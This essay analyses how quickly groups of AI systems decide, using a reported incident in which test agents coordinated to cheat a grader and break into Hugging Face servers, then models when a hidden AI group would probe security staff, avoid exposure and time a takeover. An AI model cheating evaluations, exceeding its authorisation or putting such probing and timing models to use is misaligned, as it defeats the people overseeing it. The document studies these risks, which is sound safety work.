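| 11 July, 04:40 | 54 | The same agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers |
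| 11 July, 16:00 | 65 | Over 90% of the established members had joined the attack |
| 12 July, 01:30 | 74 | Many runs ended at once |
| 13 July, 07:33 | 105 | The first agent began signing its messages |

Few human organisations could bring 53 strangers together and have them working on a common problem within three hours. But the agents exchanged messages slowly for machines. They posted about 22 messages each in those three hours, or one every eight minutes, probably because they spent most of the time on their own work. At that rate, a full round of discussion would have taken minutes, which is much closer to the five-minute rounds in the examples of Byzantine agreement than to the tenth of a second that a message takes to cross the world.

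The chief coordinator had the same task as the founder but a much larger budget, so it could work longer before its run ended. The founder sent it a file of notes and let it take over. Nobody elected the coordinator or bargained with it. By about 13:00 on 9 July it had handed out 31 assignments, roughly one every nine minutes, and Wijk and colleagues estimate that it made about a fifth of all assignments that day. Its share had fallen to about 5% by 11 July, when other coordinators had become more active. Of 30 agents chosen at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to it.

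The board took longer to read as it grew. By the evening of 9 July, a listing of its entries took up 14 megabytes, mostly pieces of shared files. Reading those roughly three million tokens would take more than three minutes at the 15,000 tokens a second that Zarov and colleagues assumed. One agent created a personal mailbox to avoid the full listing, but nobody ever posted in it. Another agent had the same idea about five hours later, apparently without knowing of the first attempt. Nobody clearly copied the idea until about eight hours after that, so the group took some 13 hours to start adopting a fix that any member could have explained in one sentence.

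### A new aim within half a day

The attack on Hugging Face started as a minor project. On the morning of 9 July, the founder noticed a private dataset on the site that might help with the tasks, and asked whether anyone had a login. Some agents took up the search, and about 26 hours later one of them found working logins, soon after it had started looking. For the rest of 10 July, agents asked the owners of private datasets for access, and thinking faster would not have made the owners reply sooner. A few owners agreed, but some agents got no reply.

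The discovery at 04:40 on 11 July meant that the agents no longer needed the owners' permission. A second agent confirmed that the method worked and told the others. A third dropped the project it had been working on, posted an alert and set up a part of the board for work on Hugging Face. By 06:00 the number of agents taking part was rising steeply, and hundreds more switched at around noon. By 16:00 most of the messages on the board were about the attack.

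The figure of over 90% refers to 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. About 20% of them were already involved at the time of the discovery. Some of the others may have helped only briefly.

How long this decision took depends on when the group counts as committed. The switch was under way after 80 minutes, but it took about eleven hours to include nearly all the agents. The agents probably spent much of that time on other work rather than on debate.

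The agents hardly debated and never voted. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined between about 08:00 and 09:00. It classified 97 as wanting information about how OpenAI would score them or access to the scoring system, 25 as following an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 as wanting to help their peers. An agent could have several reasons, and the researchers did not have time to check the classifications closely. Still, most of these agents seem to have joined because they had the same problem and drew the same conclusion from the same news. Ruthenis expects similar AI systems to coordinate in much the same way, except that these agents first needed a message telling them about the opportunity.

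The switch could spread in this way because each agent could join without waiting for the others and leave if the project fell short. Agents that joined late did no harm to those already taking part. A plan that required every agent to start at the same time could not spread over eleven hours, because the first to act would reveal it.

### Holds, vetoes and owners

These agents chose to let one another block actions, although according to the argument from unity, a group of like-minded AI systems is fast because no member can block the others. An agent could post HOLD to ask others to pause, VETO to forbid an action, or GO to allow one. Some files and projects had an owner, and at least one team had what the agents called the single-writer rule, under which only the owner was supposed to change a certain shared file. Holds, vetoes, assignments, plans and similar messages numbered about 3,800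 between 7 and 13 July, roughly 5% of the messages, excluding files, that the researchers could classify.

The agents needed such rules even when they had the same goal. If two of them changed a shared file at once, each could ruin the other's work. The rules slowed the agents down, but having no rules could have slowed them more.

One team of agents had prepared a modified program and stored it where they hoped the test would load it. An agent called B owned the stored copy. When the copy disappeared and B did not respond, a teammate called D had to decide whether to replace it, which would break the rule that only the owner could write to it. "Is violating single writer worse than missing?" D asked itself. D tested its own copy of the program while it waited. It then recalled that another agent had waited for a certain time before stepping in during a similar emergency. D did the same,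 announcing a countdown and uploading its copy when nobody objected. B later returned, thanked D and promised not to make changes itself.

D could not tell whether B was slow or gone, which is the problem Fischer and colleagues studied. D set a timeout and used the delay well by testing its copy. The published account leaves out how long D waited, so the case shows what kind of delay an absent member causes but not how long it lasted.

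Another agent announced a plan with higher stakes and said it would go ahead unless someone vetoed it, but it allowed only about 40 seconds. Nobody replied, and it took the silence as permission.

If the agent with the best reason to object had looked at the board at random moments, once every eight minutes on average, it would have had an 8% chance of seeing the plan in time. For a 95% chance, the window would have had to last 24 minutes. A group can shorten such a window if its members check their messages more often, but this keeps interrupting their work. Assigning one agent to watch for dangerous proposals would be quicker, though that agent would have to know enough about every project to recognise the danger.

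A hold also could not by itself stop an agent that ignored it or had not seen it. One agent posted a HOLD on a shared collection of files, then found that someone had changed them anyway. A job was about to run with the wrong contents, so the agent restored the files and posted a VETO. Another agent complained that a different agent's programs were blocking its queue and that requests to pause had gone unanswered. A third obeyed a hold even though it could see many others breaking it.

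Other checks worked. An agent that had gained access to an email account considered writing to the owner of a private dataset. It worried that this would be manipulative and asked the board for consent or a veto. The agent that had found the Hugging Face logins vetoed the idea, and the first agent obeyed. In another case, a leading agent in the attack told the whole group to hold while it prepared its next step. OpenAI reports that the group complied, and quotes one agent reasoning that it should wait for a GO or ask permission.

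A GO message could also cut deliberation short. OpenAI describes an agent that stopped before running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because its task did not allow it. Another agent then posted GO with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated the message as authorisation, dropped its objection and carried on. The deadline saved time only because the agent did not check whether its peer had the authority to approve the action.

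### Signatures after a mix-up

For more than four days, any agent could post under any name. On the morning of 13 July, an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted as another agent and set off an action that nobody wanted. Another agent worried that someone might be impersonating members on purpose.

The group responded quickly. An agent coordinating much of the remaining work announced that future GO messages would need a digital signature. The announcement refers to a "spoof" with the number 0723, which probably means 07:23, and the agent published its key at 07:33. Four more agents had published keys by 08:00, and 14 had by 09:00. At least 19 had keys before 10:00, and by the end of the day they had sent 429 signed messages, 90 of them from the agent that announced the policy.

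So the agents may have gone from a problem to a working remedy in about ten minutes, which supports the view that checking identity need not slow a group of AI systems much. However, they had gone without the remedy for the previous four days, including the whole main attack, and adopted it only because of an accident.

The signature scheme was also weaker than it looked, because a signature showed only that a message came from whoever had first claimed a name. Nothing showed that the right agent had claimed it. Members also did not always verify signatures. One agent considered verifying a signature, decided that the message looked genuine and ran the script it had received. It then reported that it had acted on signed authority. Verifying would have taken almost no time, although some agents first had to fix problems with their cryptography software.

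### Days spent on a check that did not exist

The group's worst delay came from a mistaken belief about how OpenAI would grade its members. Within an hour of the first message, an agent suggested that published information was enough to work out the flag for any task. Another found that a flag produced this way matched a real one. An agent that submitted such a flag would have passed. Greenblatt (2026) says, in a summary with the same title as the full account, that the group had this universal cheat within four hours.

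But the agents had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, which says that an agent passes only if it gets the correct flag by using the intended flaw. The agents concluded that an automated scorer would read the record of each run and fail any agent that had cheated. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

The agents therefore spent days trying to make cheating look legitimate. They tried to replace the programs they were supposed to attack, interfere with the scoring and alter the records of their own actions. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort, since most of the agents that joined it hoped to learn how the scorer worked. The group discovered the universal cheat about 70 hours before many of the runs ended, so it had what it needed for about 95% of its first 74 hours. OpenAI calls this a "failed metagame", meaning that the agents reasoned at length about how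 to satisfy the grader and got it wrong. It adds that their efforts did not improve their scores.

If the agents had thought faster, they would have reached the same wrong conclusion sooner and could have done more unnecessary work, but this delay would have remained.

Their caution was reasonable given what they had read. If the check had existed, submitting the flag would have meant failure, with no second chance. They couldn't test for the check by having one agent submit a flag, because an agent's run ended when it submitted, so it couldn't report whether the flag had passed.

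The agents understood this difficulty and tried hard to get around it. Some volunteered to end their runs after setting up a signal that would reach the board when scoring began. The first signals, on 9 July, showed only that something had read the flag. The coordinator later revived the project and had other agents recruit volunteers that had nearly used up their budgets. Many attempts failed on 10 July. Early on 11 July, a volunteer helped by a dozen or more agents revealed the beginning of the command that started the scorer. None of the attempts that Wijk and colleagues traced revealed whether a submission had passed.

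Some of these volunteers gave up a lot. One still had a very large budget and at first worried that ending its run would waste its own chance. It agreed after other agents urged it to, but the researchers could not determine the result of its attempt. A unified group would find volunteers more easily because no member would have a task of its own to lose, but it would still need a way to learn the result.

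The belief was also self-reinforcing. The agents called a member "poisoned" if it had already seen the flag for its task illegitimately, because they thought the scorer would notice. They warned newcomers not to look. The founder passed the belief on in its notes to the coordinator, and the coordinator made defeating the supposed check its main objective. Over a thousand agents, nearly all copies of one model, seem to have accepted the same reading of the same paper.

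The agents corrected themselves much faster when the evidence appeared on the board. One agent volunteered for an experiment that risked crashing its own computer, then failed to report back. Within about ten minutes, the others concluded that the damage was permanent and warned everyone not to repeat the test.

Predictions about the outside world took longer to test. The agents' computers sometimes reset without warning, and several projects depended on knowing when, but the agents could test a forecast only by waiting for the next reset. On 9 July one agent told a team to prepare for a wave of resets that evening, on very little evidence. The wave did not come as predicted, and other agents quickly rejected the theory. Another agent later used a similar forecast to persuade some members to hurry their plans, but the next wave came much later than forecast. The group eventually set up automatic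 logging and learned a minor detail about the resets early on 12 July.

### How long people took

People were also slow, mainly because they did not understand what was happening. Agents had been leaving messages for one another during training since May, and an internal OpenAI team saw some of this activity late that month. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an earlier version of the message board. OpenAI says in its technical report that the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

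OpenAI took the package store offline on 5 July, within a day of the agents' heavy use crashing it. The next day the company switched to a fresh copy, which erased the old message board. The leaders handling the incident did not realise how important the board was. OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July, and the agents had a new board the next day.

Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, two days after they first broke in. OpenAI noticed nothing until 19 July, eight days after the break-in, when an alert flagged suspicious activity on its own systems. It began stopping the tests that day and linked them to the Hugging Face break-in the next day.

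At that rate, a group of AI systems that took three days to choose a plan would have gone unnoticed. However, OpenAI had not turned on its monitoring of the agents' reasoning for these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Under its new rules, staff who receive one of the most serious alerts should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If the monitors and rules work, a group that posts its plans openly for hours will have much less time than this one had.

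### How far the record can be trusted

Many of the runs were millions of tokens long, and three people could not read everything in six days, so Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. This was one of the two models that had taken part in the incident. It made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They warn that it may have made the agents look better coordinated than they were. They also cannot rule out that it deliberately misled them, though they found no case of this.

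The times are estimates too. The records did not include the time of each action, so the researchers worked it out from moments when an agent happened to check the clock. When they hid a known time and tried to predict it, the typical error was about 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours. They put an agent's first commands on Hugging Face's servers at about 16:00 on 11 July, but in reasoning quoted by OpenAI, an agent put what seems to be the same event at 17:24. A discrepancy like this matters little for a change that took eleven hours, but more for steps that took minutes.

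Nobody knows how the group would have ended if left alone. The eleven agents that the analysis ranked as the most important coordinators of the attack had all stopped by early 12 July, most likely because an outside process killed their runs. Without that, they might have discovered their mistake about the scorer a day later or continued until their budgets ran out.

The 1,200 agents were also an unrepresentative sample. Tens of thousands of agents were running, and most of those that found the board had already started looking for ways to cheat. Over 90% of the established members joined the attack, but the same share of all the agents might not have.

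The group was not unified either. Each agent had its own task and budget, and most seem to have joined the board to get help with that task. Many came to care about what they called the "collective", and shared discoveries that brought them no benefit. But some refused to take part in the attack, and one limited what it would do because it thought going further would be unethical. This dissent hardly slowed the rest, because no plan needed everyone's consent.

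The researchers found between three and six agents that considered alerting people, but none that did. This weakens the expectation that a single loyal member would quickly expose a conspiracy, although the agents had no easy way to reach a person, and some thought that reporting was not their job.

The agents were trying to pass a test, not to take control from people, and most of their choices were easy to reverse. They seldom tried to hide from people, so they could post freely on a board that any member could read. A group planning a takeover would have to choose more carefully whom to tell, and would have more reason to check its plan before acting.

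### Swarm, sudden turn or slow takeover

Observers disagree about how well the agents worked together. The newsletter Import AI (2026) expresses concern that AI systems are both better at coordinating than people and "much, much faster". The first few hours on the board and the speed with which agents adopted signatures support this. The broken holds and the 40-second veto window better support OpenAI's view that the swarm was "not a perfectly coherent intelligence".

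OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication began as a side effect of training its models to work in teams. It now trains them to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority to give them. If this succeeds, a future group would decide somewhat more slowly, because its members would no longer act on just a GO from an unfamiliar agent.

*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, which Anderson published on the same day as the investigators' account, puts less weight on organisation. Anderson works for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on how AI systems interact. Anderson warns of "sudden turns", in which many instances start to misbehave at about the same time because they share a situation or pick up an idea from one another. Such a group would not need to negotiate, so its decision latency would be little more than the time the news took to spread.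 The switch on 11 July looks much like this, though it took hours. Anderson adds that it is unclear how strongly the misbehaviour spread, because the agents that found the board may have been ready to misbehave anyway.

Anderson also expects rogue swarms to develop more ambitious goals than their members start with, because agents with big goals need more help. The incident gives only mixed support for this. The agents adopted far more ambitious methods over the four days, but they were still trying to pass the same test.

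Cotra's personal view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* is more alarming. She thinks the incident was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating by AI models that was publicly known six months earlier. She expects that within another six months the most advanced agents will probably be able to keep a group of AI systems running secretly inside an AI company. Such a group could recruit each new model, weaken the company's monitoring and gain control as people handed over more work.

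On that path, the group could take months to make its most important decisions, as long as it stayed hidden. Cotra thinks the July agents could easily have been sneakier if they had been trying to fool people instead of an automated scorer. But secrecy would probably have slowed them down, since they grew from one member to 53 in three hours by posting where any agent could find them.

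## Models of when to act and when to wait

A group of AI systems that could stay hidden for months would still have to choose when to act. If it acted too early, people might easily stop it. If it waited too long, its developers might retrain it, replace it with a newer model or find out what it was planning. The choice would depend heavily on how people were likely to respond, which the group could not predict by reasoning alone.

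### Learning how people would react

Suppose a plan depends on how often a company's security staff investigate small irregularities, such as a program that uses slightly too much memory. The group knows that the staff investigate either 60% or 40% of them, and it wants to go ahead only if the figure is 40%. It can cause one irregularity a day and see whether the staff investigate it. One day's result is weak evidence, because in either case the staff will investigate some irregularities and ignore others.

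*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) presents an efficient method for such problems, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War to judge batches of shells while testing as few as possible. After each observation, the observer compares how likely the results so far would be under each hypothesis, and stops once the ratio is large enough, rather than fixing the number of observations in advance. For a 1% chance of error in either direction, the ratio has to reach 99 to 1 in favor of one hypothesis. Here, each investigation multiplies the ratio by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each ignored irregularity divides it by 1.5, so the test ends when one outcome has happened 12 more times than the other.

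If the two possible chances are *q* and 1 − *q*, where *q* is the larger, and the allowed error is *e*, then

average number of observations ≈ (1 − 2*e*) × ln((1 − *e*)/*e*) / ((2*q* − 1) × ln(*q*/(1 − *q*))).

This is a special case of a formula in TU Berlin's *Wald's Sequential Probability Ratio Test (SPRT)*. For 60% and 40% with an error of 1%, the formula gives an average of about 56 observations. The true average is about 59, because the lead has to be a whole number. At one observation a day, the group would need about eight weeks.

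Thinking faster would not shorten the test, because the only work after each observation is a single multiplication. A cleverer test would not help either, because Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average. The test would take at least 12 days, even if every day gave the same result. A test with a set length would take more than four months here. Doerks, Ekström and Wang (2026), in *The relative efficiency of sequential tests*, calculate that Wald's test needs about 58% fewer observations on average at this level of accuracy.

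| Chances to tell apart | Allowed error | Average number of observations |
|---|---|---|
| 70% or 30% | 1% | 13 |
| 60% or 40% | 10% | 22 |
| 60% or 40% | 1% | 56 |
| 60% or 40% | 0.1% | 85 |
| 55% or 45% | 1% | 224 |

Reducing the chance of error from 1% to 0.1% takes only about 50% more observations. Detecting a smaller difference takes many more, since halving the gap between the two chances roughly quadruples the number needed.

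A large group could try to save time by causing 56 irregularities on the same day. This would work if the responses were independent, but security staff talk to one another and would probably treat that many irregularities in a day as an incident. TU Berlin warns that applying the standard test to dependent observations can make the real error rate many times higher than intended.

Intelligence helps more before the test begins. The group might read the company's old incident reports and become 90% confident that the staff ignore most irregularities. If it was right, it would then need only about 30 observations to become 99% confident. A group with good enough records might need none. But if the staff had changed their habits since those reports, its confidence would be misplaced.

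Each probe may also expose the group. If the chance is 1% per probe, the full test will expose the group about 42% of the time. A group that considered exposure as bad as a wrong answer would do better to stop once one outcome led by five. This would take about 19 days on average, give the wrong answer 12% of the time and expose the group 17% of the time. The group would have a 74% chance of getting the right answer undetected, compared with 58% for the full test. The risk of exposure can therefore make a group decide sooner, on weaker evidence, even though hiding its messages would slow its discussions.

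Some facts cannot be observed repeatedly. The July agents' mistake about grading lasted partly because an agent could not report back after submitting its answer. A group also could not learn how governments respond to an attempted takeover by trying it 56 times. It would have to generalise from smaller incidents, and observing more of them would not reveal how different a real attempt would be.

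### How long to wait

Waiting can also make a group stronger. It might gain access to more computers, or people might come to rely on it for more of their work. But each month of waiting carries a risk that the opportunity to act will disappear. The model below illustrates how to calculate this trade-off, using invented numbers.

Let *p* be the chance that an attempt would succeed today, and suppose that the chance of failure shrinks at a rate *g* per month. Let *h* be the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that waiting ends the opportunity to act. If the group plans to act after *t* months, its overall chance of success is

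e^(−*ht*) × (1 − (1 − *p*)e^(−*gt*)).

The factor e^(−*ht*) is the chance that the group still has its opportunity, and the rest is the chance that the attempt then works. Setting the derivative to zero gives

best wait = (1/*g*) × ln((1 − *p*)(*g* + *h*)/*h*),

or no wait at all if the result is negative. Suppose that *p* is 20% and *g* is 0.1 a month.

| Hazard rate per month | Best wait | Overall chance of success |
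|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 16 months | 61% |
| 0.1 | 5 months | 31% |
| 0.4 | None | 20% |

The group should wait as long as the monthly percentage growth in its chance of success exceeds the hazard rate. At the start, that chance is 20% and grows by eight percentage points a month, which is 40% of its value. With a hazard rate of 0.4, the group therefore gains nothing by waiting.

Fast thinking matters in this model mainly because it could raise *g*. A group that found security flaws or worked out better plans more quickly would gain strength sooner.

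| Growth rate *g* per month | Best wait if *h* is 0.02 | Best wait if *h* is 0.1 | Best wait if *h* is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16 months | 5 months | None |
| 1 | 3.7 months | 2.2 months | 1 month |
| 10 | 18 days | 13 days | 9 days |

Growing a hundred times faster shortens the group's 16-month wait only 26-fold, because the faster group waits for better odds. The slow group acts when its attempt has an 83% chance of working, while the fast one waits until success is almost certain. When the hazard rate is 0.4, faster growth makes the group wait longer, because it makes waiting worth the risk.

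However, faster thought raises *g* only if the group gets stronger by thinking. If its strength depends on factories building more robots or on power companies connecting it to their networks, people largely determine how fast it gets stronger. Fast thinking might still help it predict people, which would reduce the probing described earlier and could raise *p*.

In this model, the group knows all the numbers at the start, so it could choose its date immediately and then wait. The 16 months would therefore not count as decision latency. A real group would have to guess the hazard rate, and guessing too high or too low would reduce its chance of success. If the true rate is 0.02 but the group believes it is 0.1, it will act after five months and have a 46% chance of success instead of 61%. If the true rate is 0.1 but the group believes it is 0.02, it will wait 16 months and have a 17% chance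 instead of 31%. The group would therefore have good reason to keep the decision open and change its date as it learned more, such as when its developers planned to replace it. If they announced a retirement date, the group might do best to keep growing stronger until just before then.

Replacement matters less if the new model has the same goals. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers three ways an AI system that secretly pursues its own goals could gain from its successors. They might happen to share its goals, reward it for helping them, or inherit its goals because it had interfered with their training. Redwood doubts all three. A successor could easily have different goals, the two models could not agree on a reward in advance, and a system that had to work in secret might find it at least as hard as its developers did to give a new model the goals it wanted.

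If half of all replacements shared the group's aims and could carry on its plan, only the other half would count towards the hazard rate. A rate of 0.1 would fall to 0.05, and the best wait would rise from five months to nine.

### What would make an attempt worthwhile

In the model, the group cares only about succeeding. Carlsmith gives a fuller list of what an AI system would need before it tried to seize power. The system would have to be able to plan, act on its plans and consider plans that involve seizing power. It would also have to follow a plan consistently, because a plan that takes months can fail if the system abandons it halfway.

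The system would also have to care about the world far enough into the future to benefit from power. An AI system that has ten minutes to finish a coding task gains nothing by stealing computers if the theft would take an hour. In the waiting model, a system that cared only about the next three months would not wait 16 months, so it would have to act early or not at all.

Even a system that met all these conditions might prefer to behave. Carlsmith compares such a system to an employee who considers hacking her company's payment system to steal money. Her choice depends on how much she wants the money, how likely she is to get away with it, how bad it would be to get caught, how reluctant she is to steal and how satisfied she is with her job.

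These considerations fit into a simple calculation. Let *S* be the value the AI system places on a successful attempt, after subtracting whatever it dislikes about the steps involved. Let *F* be the value of a failed attempt and *N* the value of not trying. An attempt is better than never trying if the chance of success is greater than

(*N* − *F*) / (*S* − *F*).

Suppose success is worth 100, never trying is worth 40 and failure is worth 0. Trying is then worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 40%. If failure is worth −100 instead, the chance must be above 70%. With the growth rate of 0.1 and a starting chance of 20%, the chance would reach 40% after about three months and 70% after about ten. An AI system that rated failure as worse would therefore wait much longer, even if it thought just as fast.

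People could also change the calculation by making good behaviour more attractive. Redwood proposes offering AI systems a donation to a foundation that would look after their interests if they reveal their true aims, report security flaws and stop sabotaging safety research. If such a deal raised the value of not trying from 40 to 60, a system that valued failure at 0 would need a 60% chance of success, rather than 40%, for trying to be worthwhile. The main obstacle is that the AI system would have to believe people would pay.

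Carlsmith thinks many arguments about AI risk leave out these details because they are about a superintelligence that could easily take over in many different ways. Such a system would have little reason to fear failure and could choose another method if it disliked one, so it would only need to see some benefit in taking over.

The claim that a united AI would decide almost instantly is most plausible when the group is already strong. If its chance of success is already 95% and *g* is 0.1, acting at once is the better choice under the waiting model for any hazard rate above about 0.5% a month. But such a group would normally have been weaker earlier, and would have had to decide repeatedly then whether to act or keep waiting. When it finally acted, it might be following a plan made long before.

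At the other extreme, an AI system may never get a good chance to seize power. Redwood describes a fictional model called CoCo-Q, which automates software engineering at a leading AI company in March 2028. CoCo-Q would like to seize power and finds several security flaws in its data centre, but none gives it a promising way to do so. It occasionally sabotages safety research but never attempts a takeover. Its more capable successor, CoCo-R, enters use in December 2028, which eventually leads to a takeover. A deal might appeal to CoCo-Q, because the deals Redwood has in mind are for systems with at most about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future by themselves.

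### Why some attempts might come too early

Competition could push even a careful AI system to act when its odds are poor. Suppose its chance of defeating people doubles each year, but the number of equally strong AI systems with incompatible aims triples. Its chance of defeating people and then beating all its rivals falls by a third each year, so it would do best to act immediately, even if that chance was tiny. Systems that gained strength slowly would be under the most pressure, since they would fall further behind with each new release.

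Errors of judgment could also lead to early attempts. For example, 100 independent AI systems might each do best to wait 16 months. Each estimates its own best wait, and the estimates are correct on average but vary with a standard deviation of four months. The system with the shortest estimate will typically act after about six months, when an attempt has a 56% chance of working, instead of 83% at 16 months. Adding more systems would make the first attempt come even earlier, because the first system to act is always the one that most underestimates the wait.

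A unified actor could avoid much of this problem by pooling its members' estimates. If their errors were independent, the average of 100 estimates would have a standard deviation of less than two weeks. Unity would then delay the first attempt. The benefit would be much smaller if the members were copies of one model and made the same mistake. The group would also need some way to stop an impatient member from acting on its own estimate.

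Those who expect AI systems to be patient can reply that a system with a real chance of taking over would judge its chances well, and that one foolish enough to act far too soon would achieve little. This is reasonable for the most capable systems, but a model could be brilliant at hacking and still be poor at predicting what governments will do, or at weighing its present aims against what it might want after retraining.

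One system's early failure could also change the best time for the others to act. People who had just stopped one attempt would probably search for more, which would raise the hazard rate for every AI system still hiding. Some might decide to act immediately, before the search reached them. In the waiting model, if the group's chance of success was still 20%, a jump in the hazard rate from 0.02 to 0.4 would cut the best wait from 16 months to zero. The group could decide this very quickly if it already had a plan.

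### Why others might wait for years

A system that was confident of surviving might do better to wait. In *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, Yampolskiy argues that a hostile AI would gain a great deal by building trust first. People would let it run their power grids, financial systems, hospitals and supply chains because it was useful, and after decades of growing dependence they could hardly resist it. Yampolskiy thinks the delay might matter little to an AI because it would not age.

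However, a system that does not age can still lose its chance to act. In the waiting model, with a starting chance of 20%, a 20-year wait is best if *g* is 0.01 a month and the hazard rate is just under 1% a year. A wait that long would make sense only if developers were extremely unlikely to replace the system, retrain it or discover its aims. That seems doubtful given how often companies release new models, unless each new model shared the old one's aims.

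Yampolskiy's argument is stronger if the hazard rate falls as people become more dependent on AI. A hospital can easily replace an AI system it installed last month, but replacing one that has run every department for ten years could be dangerous. An AI system might then accept a high risk for the first few years to reach a much safer position. Once there, it could wait as long as its chance of success kept growing, though it would also have less need to attack.

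Christiano describes how training could unintentionally teach AI systems to be patient. Suppose a model tampers with the computer it runs on, and people notice and train it not to do so again. He considers it unclear whether the model would learn to stop misbehaving or learn that small acts of misbehaviour get caught and only something much bigger is worth trying. In the second case, people would see fewer early failures and so have less warning.

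He also compares a takeover by many AI systems to a revolt or a coup. As long as people seem firmly in control, each system behaves well because it expects the others to help stop any rebellion. If they all expected a rebellion to succeed, each would have reason to join. A war or another shock could weaken human control and make success look more likely. Some systems might then start to act strangely, which would persuade others that people were losing control, and so on.

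If 600 out of 1,000 systems had to join for a takeover to succeed, one defector would change very little. If a crisis reduced the number needed to 50, a few defectors might be enough to bring in the rest. Years of apparent calm could be followed by a change that took only hours, as when most of the established July agents switched to the attack on Hugging Face within about eleven hours. During the calm, each system would have a standing reason to obey and would reconsider only when the others' behaviour changed, so the systems would not spend those years deliberating.

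A unified group of AI systems would not need a crisis to learn whether its own members would join. But it would still have trouble learning whether AI systems outside the group would support or oppose it, and their choice might decide the outcome.

### Timing in written scenarios

Stories about AI takeovers often involve long delays, even when the AI systems think very fast. In AI 2027, a fictional account of how AI might develop, a company has 300,000 copies of the model Agent-4 in September 2027, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person. AI 2027 counts human thought as ten words a second, so each copy thinks at about 500 words, or roughly 670 tokens, a second. That is slightly slower than the 750 tokens a second that OpenAI advertised for GPT-5.6 Sol on Ultrafast in 2026.

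Agent-4 knows that its aims differ from the company's, but it does not try to escape. It expects the company to trust it to design its successor, Agent-5, and plans to make Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4. People find signs of sabotage, and a committee of company and government representatives considers whether to stop using Agent-4. In one of the scenario's two endings, the committee votes 6–4 to continue using it.

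Agent-4 also has trouble working out what it wants because it has many conflicting drives. It postpones most of these questions and gives Agent-5 the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. A united AI could plausibly decide on a plan quickly this way, even when its members have not settled the plan's ultimate purpose.

In the ending of *AI 2027* that follows the vote, people grow more trusting with every week that passes without a betrayal. The AI that then runs the world spends about three months covering large areas with factories and solar panels. It kills nearly everyone in mid-2030, almost three years after Agent-4 first schemed against its developers. At 50 times human speed, an AI could do well over a century of thinking in that time. But the AI systems use most of those years to gain trust and build industry, so they do not need three years to decide.

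Yudkowsky and Soares tell a different story, in which a company called Galvanic runs its new model, Sable, on 200,000 graphics chips for 16 hours to solve mathematical problems. According to SuperSummary's study guide to their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Sable's way of thinking changes so much within an hour that Galvanic's safety monitors no longer work reliably. Before the run ends, Sable decides that it wants to escape and finds a way to influence its future training.

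The book equates the 16 hours with 14,000 years of human thought, if each step of Sable's reasoning counts as one English word. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes the book's assumptions. Sable takes 100 steps a second on each of 200,000 chips, while a person thinks 200 words a minute for 16 hours a day. A single chain would complete only about 30 days of human thought during the run, so nearly all of the 14,000 years comes from running chains in parallel. In the story this works unusually well because the chips share what they learn as if they were parts of one mind. AI in Context notes that today's most powerful models cannot do this, and its video based on the story replaces the single mind with many separate copies.

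After its first night, Sable moves much more slowly. It has to wait several days for Galvanic to release it to other companies. Later, it replaces a smaller public model with one of its own design and spends two months gathering money, followers and equipment. After another three months, it worries most about rival AI systems and sabotages the companies building them. Some military laboratories remain out of reach, and the danger that they will produce a competitor is one reason Sable releases a deadly virus. In the waiting model, the rivals raise the hazard rate. Sable does not become superintelligent until three years after it first emerged.

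| Scenario | When the AI turns against people | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | By September 2027 | It builds a successor within about two months, and the attack comes in mid-2030 |
| Sable | During a 16-hour run | It leaves the company within days or weeks, and releases a virus after more than five months |
| CoCo-Q | By March 2028 | It never attempts a takeover |
| Christiano's talk | No date | AI systems do much of the world's work before any takeover |
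| Yampolskiy's article | No date | The AI waits for years or decades |

These intervals are assumptions, not evidence of how long a takeover would take. AI 2027 compares guessing the strategy of such capable systems to predicting the moves of a far better chess player. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise say on their book's website, in *Why did you pick this setup?*, that the Sable story follows an arbitrary one of many routes to the same end. They predict that people would lose but do not claim to know the schedule.

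Still, the stories show which delays their authors expect fast thinking to remove. Sable needs less than a day to choose its first plan, but it can't leave until Galvanic releases it. If the company had tested the model for another three months, Sable would have had to wait or find another way out.

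## Human groups that decided in secret

Secrecy and doubt can delay a decision even when nobody can block it. Some human groups had one person in charge, or members who all wanted the same thing, but had to work in secret, so their decisions show how long these delays can last. One of the best-documented cases is the American decision to raid Osama bin Laden's hideout in Pakistan in 2011.

### Eight months for one president

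In August 2010 the CIA traced a man it believed was bin Laden's courier to a high-walled compound in Abbottabad. President Obama ordered a raid on it more than eight months later. The dates below come from the White House's *Press Briefing by Senior Administration Officials* (2011) and the political scientist Graham Allison's *How It Went Down* (2012).

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| August 2010 | The CIA found the compound |
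| Early September | The CIA began to go through its assessments with Obama |
| December | The CIA's counterterrorism team was 60% confident that bin Laden lived there |
| Late January 2011 | Obama first reviewed the ways to capture or kill him |
| Mid-February | Officials judged the evidence sound enough to plan an operation |
| 14 March | Obama chaired the first of five meetings on the subject |
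| 28 April | His advisers voted at the fifth meeting |
| 29 April | Obama ordered the raid |

Obama was the only veto player. At the last meeting, the defence secretary, Robert Gates, and the vice president, Joe Biden, voted against the raid, but Obama ordered it the next morning. Disagreement may have lengthened the earlier meetings, but more than six of the eight months passed before those meetings began.

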